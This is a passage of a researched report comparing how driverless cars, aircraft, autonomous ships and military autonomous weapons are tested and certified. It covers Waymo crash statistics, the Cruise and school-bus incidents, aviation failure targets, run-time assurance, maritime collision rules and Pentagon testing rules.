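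The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, has since checked part of this independently, using about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The second figure is almost the same as Waymo's own. The full paper, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of them 40 per cent less often. Most of the remaining rear-end crashes are therefore probably ones in which somebody hit the Waymo. The 40 per cent reduction suggests that the cars' cautious braking is not surprising the drivers behind, since that would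 be expected to make other vehicles hit them more often than human-driven cars.

### How the comparison works

Comparing a raw count of Waymo's crashes with one for human drivers would be mislading because companies and people report different things. A federal order requires companies to report even minor contact, and until a change in 2025 this included a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour, and few people would call the police about a collision that minor.

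Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on outcomes that both sets of data record in a similar way, such as injuries and airbag deployments. It leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or nothing touched it, because police statistics don't count such vehicles either. This is consistent, but if a car stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the car that stopped is missing from the figures, whether it was a Waymo or driven by a human.

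The crash rate for human drivers comes from police reports and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes motorways. Within each county, the researchers give more weight to the places where Waymo drives most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. They can't adjust for time of day, because the traffic estimates are annual averages.

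Waymo then corrects the human injury-crash figures for crashes that were not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so every 68 on record represent about 100 real ones. Waymo does not apply this correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries, for which no good estimate exists. The 32 per cent is a national figure, and the true one may be different in San Francisco or Phoenix.

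Comparisons with human drivers also have to use the same units. A driverless fleet's crash rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, but public statistics often count crashes, and the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a fleet's rate. A fleet with 2.5 crashed cars per million miles would be about 25 per cent better than human drivers on that figure, but would look about 30 per cent worse on the first.

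Data from San Francisco show how much these choices matter. Waymo's cars there had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and this table compares that rate with different figures for human drivers.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's published benchmark for San Francisco | 6.71 | 90% |
| The same, without the correction for unreported crashes | 4.57 | 85% |
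| The same, counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles | 3.73 | 82% |
| Waymo's published benchmark for Phoenix | 1.95 | 66% |

Waymo does much better than human drivers in every row, but its advantage over San Francisco's drivers is tenfold in the first row and only threefold in the last. The choice of outcome can change the result even more. For police-reportable crashes of every severity, IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this difference may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If the police record fewer minor crashes in San Francisco than elsewhere, the human crash rate there is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

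Waymo's publicity also relies on the correction for unreported crashes. In September the company called it "unequivocal" that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between 1,024 expected crashes and 183 actual ones. Without the correction it would be about 510, which is still a large benefit but makes "at least" 841 hard to justify.

### What the miles can support

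Waymo has plenty of data on its own minor crashes but no reliable human rate to compare it with. People leave so many minor crashes unreported that Waymo itself doesn't think anyone can estimate a human rate for the lightest collisions with much certainty.

The evidence on injuries is strong. Chance can't explain the difference between 183 crashes and the expected total of about 1,000. No plausible error in the benchmark would remove the difference either, since the human crash rate would have to be less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate to equal the rate for its cars. The estimated reduction has also stayed close to 80 per cent since the 7.1-million-mile study, although each later total includes the earlier miles.

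Serious injuries are rarer, but the difference is so large that few events are needed to show it. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent. The count may also rise, because Waymo relies on the police report to class a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" until it gets one. If three pending cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would drop from 95 to 90 per cent.

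Waymo says that its cars haven't yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant reduction in deaths, and it gives no separate count of deaths. At least two people have died in crashes involving its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him.

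At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet as deadly as those drivers would have two or fewer about 43 per cent of the time, so two deaths are no evidence that Waymo's cars are more or less deadly. By the 3/*p* reasoning, a test that allowed two deaths would need 578 million miles. Waymo's total was a little over 220 million in March 2026, so it is adding about 50 million a quarter and could reach 578 million around the end of 2027. By then its cars will probably have been in more fatal crashes, if only because other people drive into them, and each one would raise the required mileage. The national rate is also a rough guide to city streets, where traffic is slower than on rural roads but there are more pedestrians.

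The record on serious injuries gives some reason to expect fewer deaths, since the same crashes tend to cause both. Waymo also points out that its cars don't speed, drink or look at a phone. Both arguments reasonably support a prior belief about deaths, but they don't measure the death rate.

### Objections to Waymo's figures

Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. An obvious worry is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report crashes, that its methods have passed peer review, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study largely resolves the worry about crashes, because its researchers read the federal reports and decided for themselves which ones to count. But no law requires companies to publish their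 mileage, so IIHS had to use the figures that Waymo volunteers, and an error in them would affect every rate in both studies.

Critics also say that the cars drive in favourable places, because they keep to city streets that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Matching the benchmark to the same areas makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform elsewhere. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the published comparison excludes motorways. Waymo is now preparing to carry passengers in Denver, where it snows, and is moving to a sixth-generation system and a new car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. The figures alone can't show how many of the 271 million miles still count after these changes, so an assessor would have to decide.

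Nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven with nobody on board, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IIHS study, so there was often no one in the car to injure. Waymo replies convincingly that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes. According to the same report, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. This is harder to dismiss, because crashes on slow streets are less severe. It affects the number of crashes less, though, and Waymo's weighting by location should correct for some of it.

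When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, it can send a request for information to a person at a remote centre. Waymo says that an independent audit found the arrangement in line with good industry practice. The service's record reflects the work of both the cars and the remote staff. Whether the car or a person found the solution matters little when judging whether the service is safe, but if Waymo doubled the fleet without hiring more remote staff, the old figures would be weaker evidence about the new service.

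Critics also complain that beating the average driver is too easy, and the standard in British law is a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for constantly attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Still, to match Waymo, a careful driver would need to have less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes, a demanding standard that some drivers surely meet.

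The objection about rare disasters is the hardest to answer. Even if a particular kind of catastrophe had never happened in 271 million miles, we could rule out only rates above about one per 90 million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. At Waymo's present pace, that rate would mean a catastrophe about every five months.

### What other companies publish

No other fleet's record can be compared with Waymo's. The IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads and judged 159 of them likely to be reported to the police. Waymo had 89 of these, some with a safety driver on board. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had 50, Zoox had 10, and all the others together had 10. Zoox doesn't publish how far it has driven, so we can't tell whether 10 crashes is a good record or a bad one.

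*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types because mileage data are missing. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a driverless fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the fleet is relatively good at intersections. But a fleet with ten times the human rate of every type of crash would have the same mix as human drivers, so a regulator can't use this method to judge whether a fleet is safe.

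Tesla had driven only about 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, according to 快科技, and the IIHS study didn't include it. Human drivers in that study had 4.06 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.28 for Waymo, according to the same report. At the human rate, there would be one or two crashes over Tesla's distance, so a Tesla record of none or three would show little. Tesla has driven far more miles with the supervised version of its software, but those miles don't show how it performs without a driver, because a human was there to prevent some of the crashes.

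Chinese operators such as Baidu and Pony.ai announce how many rides they have given and how far their cars have driven. But the American reporting order doesn't cover crashes in China, so researchers can't repeat the IIHS analysis of Waymo for those fleets. The distances show how busy the services are, but judging their safety would also require a matching list of crashes.

California collected mileage from companies with driverless permits, which once gave outsiders enough data to roughly compare Cruise with human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise crashed more often, around 60 times per million miles. Cruise had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles, and many of the crashes were probably minor. Still, the figures gave some warning about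 the company before its best-known failure.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured.

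The car moved off because its software had mistaken the collision for a minor knock to its side, after which it is sensible to pull out of traffic. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said Cruise played it a video that ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise commissioned found that staff had tried to play the full recording at several meetings with officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.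 Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024.

A tester working from a list of scenarios would probably not have thought of a pedestrian thrown in front of the car by another vehicle. A more general test could have exposed the fault, such as knocking over a dummy with the car in various ways, leaving it underneath, and checking that the car stays where it is. The UN's new rule that a car must not move after a collision until someone authorised directs it would make this a natural check. The fault came to light only through an accident with a real victim, and several regulators learned late what the car had done because they depended on the company's account.

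### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the signals are off. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and the Austin school district wrote that it had documented 19 such cases there (Michigan Public, 2025).

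In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says its cars stopped, or began to stop, for school buses but could then set off again while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It reported no collisions in the filing.

A pre-approval test could easily have included this case, because the rule is clear and a school bus is easy to borrow. But a tester would have passed the car if they had ended the run once it stopped, before the fault appeared, or if they had counted only collisions. A driving examiner who sat through the whole wait would have recorded a serious fault the first time the car moved off.

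After the update, Waymo tested its cars with real buses in Austin in December, but that didn't stop the violations either. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports another on 12 January, which brought Austin's total to 24. Cameras mounted on the buses had recorded the violations, and the district again asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school (Education Week, 2026). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining the January case and the earlier ones in Austin.

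On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after the November update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

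The update didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The fleet was driving more miles each month, and more people were looking for violations after the publicity. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update. Neither the total number of incidents nor the number of buses the cars passed correctly is public.

None of these violations appears in Waymo's crash rates, because the cars didn't hit anyone. The bus cameras and the television station caught violations that the crash-reporting system wasn't designed to find. Britain's pilot scheme requires companies to report traffic offences as well as collisions, so it should pick up more such violations if the companies themselves notice them.

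In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that by its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A staged test with a dummy would probably have given the same favourable result. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should already have been going more slowly because children were arriving at the school, which such a test doesn't measure.

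## How are aircraft, ships and military systems tested?

Waymo's cars have been in enough injury crashes to compare them with human drivers. Airliners crash too rarely for such a comparison, there are still few autonomous ships, and armies can't repeat a battle enough times to measure how often a weapon hits the wrong target. Authorities in all three fields test how systems behave, but they also need other reasons to trust those systems.

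### Where aviation's one-in-a-billion target comes from

A catastrophic failure prevents an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Regulators want each kind of catastrophic failure in a large airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities, explains how they arrived at this number. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in their systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators therefore allowed a new design one such accident in 10 million hours from all its systems together. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowed risk equally among them, giving a limit of one in a billion hours for each.

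The figure of 100 was assumed rather than counted. An aircraft with 500 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the intended risk.

Safety rules allow milder failures to happen more often than severe ones. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives the European limits for small aircraft that take off vertically, such as air taxis. In the stricter of two categories, a catastrophic failure may happen at most once in a billion hours, and a minor one at most once in 1,000.

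If a maker flies a new aircraft for 3,000 hours before certification and nothing fails, the 3/*p* rule excludes failure rates above one in 1,000 hours. That is just enough to meet the limit for minor failures. Meeting the limit for catastrophic failures would take 3 billion hours, or 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 1,000 years, so Butler and Finelli's 1993 objection applies in full.

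Test flights are still essential because they show what happens after a failure. A test pilot can shut down an engine during take-off and check whether the aircraft still climbs. If it does, engineers have good evidence that losing one engine at that point isn't catastrophic, but the test doesn't show how often engines fail.

### Redundancy and design assurance

Engineers estimate failure rates mostly by calculation. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration told them to assume that one failure may follow another on the same flight, unless the combination is extremely improbable. A single protective measure is seldom enough, so designers combine several, such as high-quality parts and a backup.

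Suppose a flight-control computer fails once in 100,000 hours. If the aircraft has two, and either can fly it, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which is ten times better than the target. But this assumes the failures are independent. If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both computers, such as a shared power supply, the aircraft will lose both about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. The FAA's later *AC 25.1309-1B* has a section on justifying the assumptions and data behind such calculations.

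A second computer doesn't protect against a bug if both computers run the same program. For software, the aviation industry relies on *design assurance*, which means checking the work more thoroughly the worse a failure would be. Its main standard, DO-178C, lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. It doesn't require developers to demonstrate a failure rate.

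One of the 71 concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the program's decisions. Suppose the software raises the spoilers, panels that help slow an aircraft after landing, only if the wheels are turning and the throttle is closed. Testers have to show that each condition can change the result by itself, so they run one case with both conditions true, one with only the wheels turning, and one with only the throttle closed.

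This test works badly for a neural network. The network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions of this kind, so a handful of inputs can run nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers it learned in training, which the test hardly examines.

Even for conventional software, nobody has shown by measurement that meeting the 71 objectives produces a failure rate below one per billion hours. The best supporting evidence is the service record. The world's airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a widely used system eventually builds up an informative record, but only after an authority has approved it.

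### Garmin's emergency Autoland

Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, lands a small aircraft when its pilot can't. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It picks an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, and flies there. It sends air traffic controllers radio messages about what it is doing so they can clear other aircraft out of the way. After landing, it brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engine.

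The FAA first certified Autoland in 2020, on the single-engined Piper M600. The approval covers emergencies only, which makes the safety argument much easier. If pilots on such aircraft became incapacitated once in 10 million flight hours, and Autoland then failed to land safely once in 100 attempts, the combination would kill people once in a billion hours. A maker could show a failure rate no higher than one in 100 with about 300 flawless test landings, because each landing is a complete trial of the function. Without Autoland, the passengers would have to land the aircraft themselves, so even a system that failed one time in ten would be a great improvement.

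That argument applies only to flights where somebody needs Autoland. On every other flight, the danger is that Autoland starts without cause and the pilots can't stop it. Three hundred landings provide almost no evidence about such a rare fault, so the maker has to rule it out through the design, which has to include a reliable way for pilots to switch the system off.

During test landings, a pilot sat at the controls ready to take over. Pilots could also have taken over in the first real emergency, on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, this happened at 23,000 feet and Autoland started automatically. The pilots were conscious, but conditions were difficult and they decided to watch the system instead of switching it off. It landed them unhurt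 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

The aircraft dated from 1984, and Blackhawk Aerospace had fitted Autoland to it only that February. According to King Air Magazine, Blackhawk said afterwards that the landing had moved the technology from theoretical to proven. One success in one attempt rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate above 95 per cent. The landing is better evidence that the tests had not missed an essential problem, such as a step that works only when a test crew has prepared the aircraft.

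Autoland's first use also involved a situation it was not designed for. Its recorded radio message reported that the pilot was incapacitated, which was untrue. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The operator praised the pilots for their "exceptional judgment", according to *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025). The false message did no harm in this case, because controllers would have cleared the runway for either emergency.

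### Run-time assurance

Just as autoland can take over from a pilot, a simple program can take over from software that engineers can't verify. In *run-time assurance*, a complex controller, perhaps a neural network, flies the aircraft while a simple monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit. If it is, a switch hands control to a simple recovery program. Engineers verify the monitor, switch and recovery program by conventional methods, but not the complex controller.

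Suppose a drone must stay above a certain height. If it descends at speed *v*, the recovery program takes *τ* seconds to respond, and the drone can then accelerate upwards at *a*, it will lose this much height before levelling off:

*vτ* + *v*² / 2*a*

A drone that takes 1 second to respond and then slows its descent at 5 m/s² loses 20 metres of height before it stops descending if it starts at 10 metres per second, and 120 metres if it starts at 30. The monitor therefore can't use one fixed warning height. It has to intervene at a greater height when the drone is descending faster, with an extra margin for errors in the measured height.

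Testers no longer have to predict everything the neural network might do, but they have several other things to check:

- **Timing.** The delay includes the sensors and the switch as well as the recovery program.
- **Awkward starting points.** The drone may be upside down or nearly stalled when the recovery program takes control.
- **Unnecessary takeovers.** A monitor that interrupts a safe landing can cause the accident it was meant to prevent.
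- **Conflicting limits.** One monitor may call for a climb to avoid a hill while another calls for a descent to stay out of an airliner's path.
- **Shared sensors.** If the controller and the monitor use the same faulty altimeter, both will be wrong.

The US Air Force has used such a system on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified controller. It compares the predicted flight path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Its designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid collisions. Pilots would have become annoyed and turned the system off if it had pulled up during normal low-level attacks. The system has saved more than ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness.

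Run-time assurance can also make it practical to show a very low failure rate by testing. Suppose a neural network would cross a limit once in 1,000 hours, and the recovery fails once in a million attempts. The overall failure rate is then one in a billion hours. To show the one-in-a-million rate, testers need 3 million successful recoveries. If each takes ten seconds, 100 computers running in real time could simulate them in about three and a half days. The result would depend on the simulator and on how well the starting points matched those in real flights. If engineers retrain the network and it crosses the limit ten times as often, the overall failure rate also rises tenfold, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

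### Guidance on machine learning in aircraft

A March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out how the agency might approve machine learning. It sorts applications into three levels. At Level 1 the software assists a person, at Level 2 it works in a team with a person, and at Level 3 it acts largely by itself. The guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it does not cover a pilotless airliner.

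EASA's counterpart to design assurance is *learning assurance*. Developers define the conditions in which the network will work and show that their data cover those conditions. They keep the test data separate from the training data and estimate how well the test results will carry over to new inputs. A company that trains a network to recognise runways from the air, for example, would have to show that its images include the right variety of wet runways, low sun and snow. Linking requirements to data partly makes up for the missing link between requirements and code, but the link is weaker because no image corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise every runway".

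In November 2025, EASA published a first formal proposal based on this work. A second, on applying it to particular parts of aviation, is to follow. The FAA's 2024 roadmap is less detailed. It distinguishes software that keeps learning in service from software that finishes learning before certification, so that the tested version is the one that flies. It recommends starting with low-risk uses. Engineers from both sides of the Atlantic have been drafting a common standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

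### Turning good seamanship into numbers

Ships on the open sea can't rely on an equivalent of air traffic control. Their officers keep clear of other ships by following the 1972 international collision regulations, which leave a lot to judgement. Any action to avoid a collision must be positive and taken "in ample time", with due regard for "good seamanship". A change of course must be large enough to notice from the other ship.

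Researchers who test automated ships usually start with the *closest point of approach*. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** its relative velocity, the time until the ships are closest is

*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between them at that moment is |**r** + **v***t*|.

Suppose an automated ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship is 4 nautical miles further north and 4 miles to the east, heading west at the same speed. The formula gives a time of 20 minutes and a distance of zero, so they will collide. Under the rules, the automated ship must give way because the other is on its starboard (right) side. If we ignore the time it takes to turn, three possible responses give these results:

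| Turn to starboard | When | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 20 minutes before the collision | 1.46 nautical miles |
| 10 degrees | 20 minutes before | 0.49 nautical miles |
| 30 degrees | 5 minutes before | 0.37 nautical miles |

In 2019, Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues proposed a method for scoring how a ship avoids a collision. The score starts from the passing distance and loses points for late action and for turns too small to notice. Thirty degrees is a common threshold for a noticeable turn. The deduction for small turns matters because an early 10-degree turn can give a greater passing distance than a late 30-degree turn, but the officer on the other ship might not notice it, conclude that nobody was giving way, and turn as well.

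Mariners can object to each of these numbers. A mile is a comfortable passing distance in the open Atlantic but impossible in a busy harbour, where ferries routinely pass much closer. Action taken in "ample time" for a small patrol boat would be far too late for a loaded tanker, which may need miles to stop. A tester can set different thresholds for different ships and waters, but someone must still decide which waters count as busy.

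Scoring a ship's computer on passing distance can also reward bad behaviour. When one ship has to give way, the rules normally require the other to keep its course and speed, so that the first can predict where it will be. A computer that turned away from everything would keep large passing distances but confuse the crews around it. The rules do let the second ship act when the first plainly isn't giving way, and require it to act once the first can no longer avoid a collision alone, but they don't define either moment by a fixed number of minutes.

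Skilled officers also adjust their course long before there is a risk of collision, which prevents difficult encounters. A test that begins with two ships on a collision course doesn't measure this skill, just as a staged cut-in doesn't measure whether a driver stays out of blind spots. Encounters with several ships are even harder, because the rules describe what two ships should do, and the correct turn for avoiding one ship can be wrong for avoiding another.

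Thomas Porathe, a Norwegian researcher, questioned in 2019 whether the rules need numbers at all, and put more weight on letting other ships see what an automated ship intends to do. This would help an officer who can't tell whether a 10-degree turn is deliberate, but a certifier couldn't use it to judge whether the intention was sensible.

One way to check a scoring method is to have experienced captains judge recordings of the same encounters, then compare their ranking with the one the scores give. Airline examiners disagreed widely when they marked the same simulated flight, and captains may too. If they do, the score could at best match their average opinion.

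### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the code as goal-based, meaning it sets aims and lets designers choose how to meet them. The code covers remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships, which should be as safe as people expect conventional ships to be and must also comply with SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea.

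The international code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026 but isn't mandatory (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* analyses a late draft, which defines an autonomous ship as one whose systems were designed and "proved" to be controlled without human help. Such a ship can still have a crew on board. The draft's definition requires proof, but the goal of matching a conventional ship doesn't specify how much proof is enough. National authorities will have to decide that, as they do for "careful and competent" driving.

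The ship's master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026). If the master is in a control room 1,000 miles away, an assessor also needs to test how quickly the master would notice a problem and what the ship would do if the satellite link failed.

Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expected to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to plan a period for gaining experience with the voluntary code. The IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032. The delay is sensible because it lets regulators see how the first ships behave before writing the binding rules. But those ships will provide little statistical evidence. If a conventional cargo ship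 had a serious collision once in 100 years of service, ten autonomous ships would need 30 years without one to show that they were no worse.

### Developmental and operational testing of weapons

Armed forces divide testing into two kinds. In *developmental testing*, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In *operational testing*, the people who will use it try it in realistic conditions against somebody playing the enemy.

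The specification for a crewless patrol boat might require it to detect a small vessel 3 miles away in 95 per cent of trials. Engineers can check this on a calm range with a vessel of the right size. In the operational test, tired sailors might run the boat at night while an opponent jams its navigation and hides among fishing boats. The boat could pass the first test and fail the second even if none of its components had broken.

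The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists what makes developmental testing hard. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often subjective, inconsistent or untestable, and black-box components leave performance unknown in untested scenarios. With no operator in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to designers, developers and testers. The methods it recommends include run-time assurance, adversarial testing and task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for particular tasks. Programmes don't have to follow the guidebook.

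The rules for the operational stage are stricter. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers keep a set of test data that developers never see. The data must represent real operations and include examples unlike those in the training data. If a company trained its software to recognise tanks in summer, the hidden set might include tanks under snow. Developers can't tune the software to these examples, much as carmakers couldn't tune their cars to Peng's random speeds and gaps.

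Testers also assess whether users can predict what the machine will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and react in time. They get access to the training data and the trained model, so they can inspect the system itself as well as observe its behaviour. But the manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, even though these include some of the systems that are hardest to predict, because the Pentagon's test procedures for them aren't mature.

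### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target is therefore autonomous, even if someone can call it off, while a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by an officer is semi-autonomous.

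Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that either kind works as expected against "adaptive adversaries", stays within the time and area commanders intended, and rarely fails. The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It also says that minimising failures doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking, so testers have to weigh mistaken attacks against missed targets.

An adaptive enemy undermines much of the statistics used for cars. Suppose a drone misidentifies one vehicle in 1,000 in ordinary tests, but always mistakes a truck with a certain painted pattern for an ambulance. Such a pattern would hardly ever appear on a road, so it would barely affect the failure rate. But an enemy who discovers the flaw can paint half its trucks that way, and the drone will then misidentify about half of them. Because the enemy chooses the situations, testers have no stable operational profile to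 sample from. Finding the worst case matters more than measuring the average, so adversarial searches, which couldn't give a crash rate for cars, are more useful here.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before anyone uses them. The officials check, among other things, that the tests were realistic and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves. Some weapons are exempt, such as a supervised system that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

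The directive covers software updates more thoroughly than Nevada's rules for cars do. After initial operational testing, any change must be tested to confirm that critical safety features still work. A new operating state, such as a mode for flying in formation, gets its own tests, and a large enough change can require testing the whole system again. The officials must repeat both reviews if the new algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those they approved.

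These rules are under revision. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS wants the definition to include software that picks targets and directs many drones, because the decision to attack is increasingly made there. With that change, testers would have to examine the command software as a weapon, as well as each drone.

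### A smaller testing office

The Pentagon's independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work as intended before troops receive them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work there, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

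In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results. The changes streamlined some processes but left the testing office less able to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Its staff told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, or ones in fields they didn't know, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

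Some weapons may receive none of this scrutiny. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 programmes using the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons were on the office's list in February 2026. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing whether or not the office oversees a programme, but without that oversight, the service that wants the weapon largely judges its own tests.

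A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would require the office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. It would also write the directive's review process into law, add testing criteria, and create a record of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

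### Why the fields rely on observation to different degrees

Aviation relies least on observed performance for its most serious claims, because the failures are too rare to observe and engineers have been able to calculate from the design how its parts fail together. Aviation authorities can demand access to the design because a maker can't sell an airliner without their approval. Machine learning weakens this approach by making part of the design unreadable. Run-time assurance therefore appeals to engineers, because it keeps the part that has to be safe simple enough to inspect.

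Driverless cars are near the other end. Nobody can read their software in this way or fully specify the traffic they drive in, but they have enough minor crashes to measure. A car can also usually stop when something goes wrong, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. A carmaker can therefore put an imperfect system on the road under supervision and learn from it.

Shipping lacks aviation's detailed numerical targets and the mileage of autonomous cars. Until more autonomous ships are in service, authorities will have to rely on simulated encounters, risk analysis and the opinions of experienced mariners. Even when more are in service, a ship crossing an ocean may go days without a close encounter, so a year of such voyages can provide less evidence than a few weeks in a busy strait.

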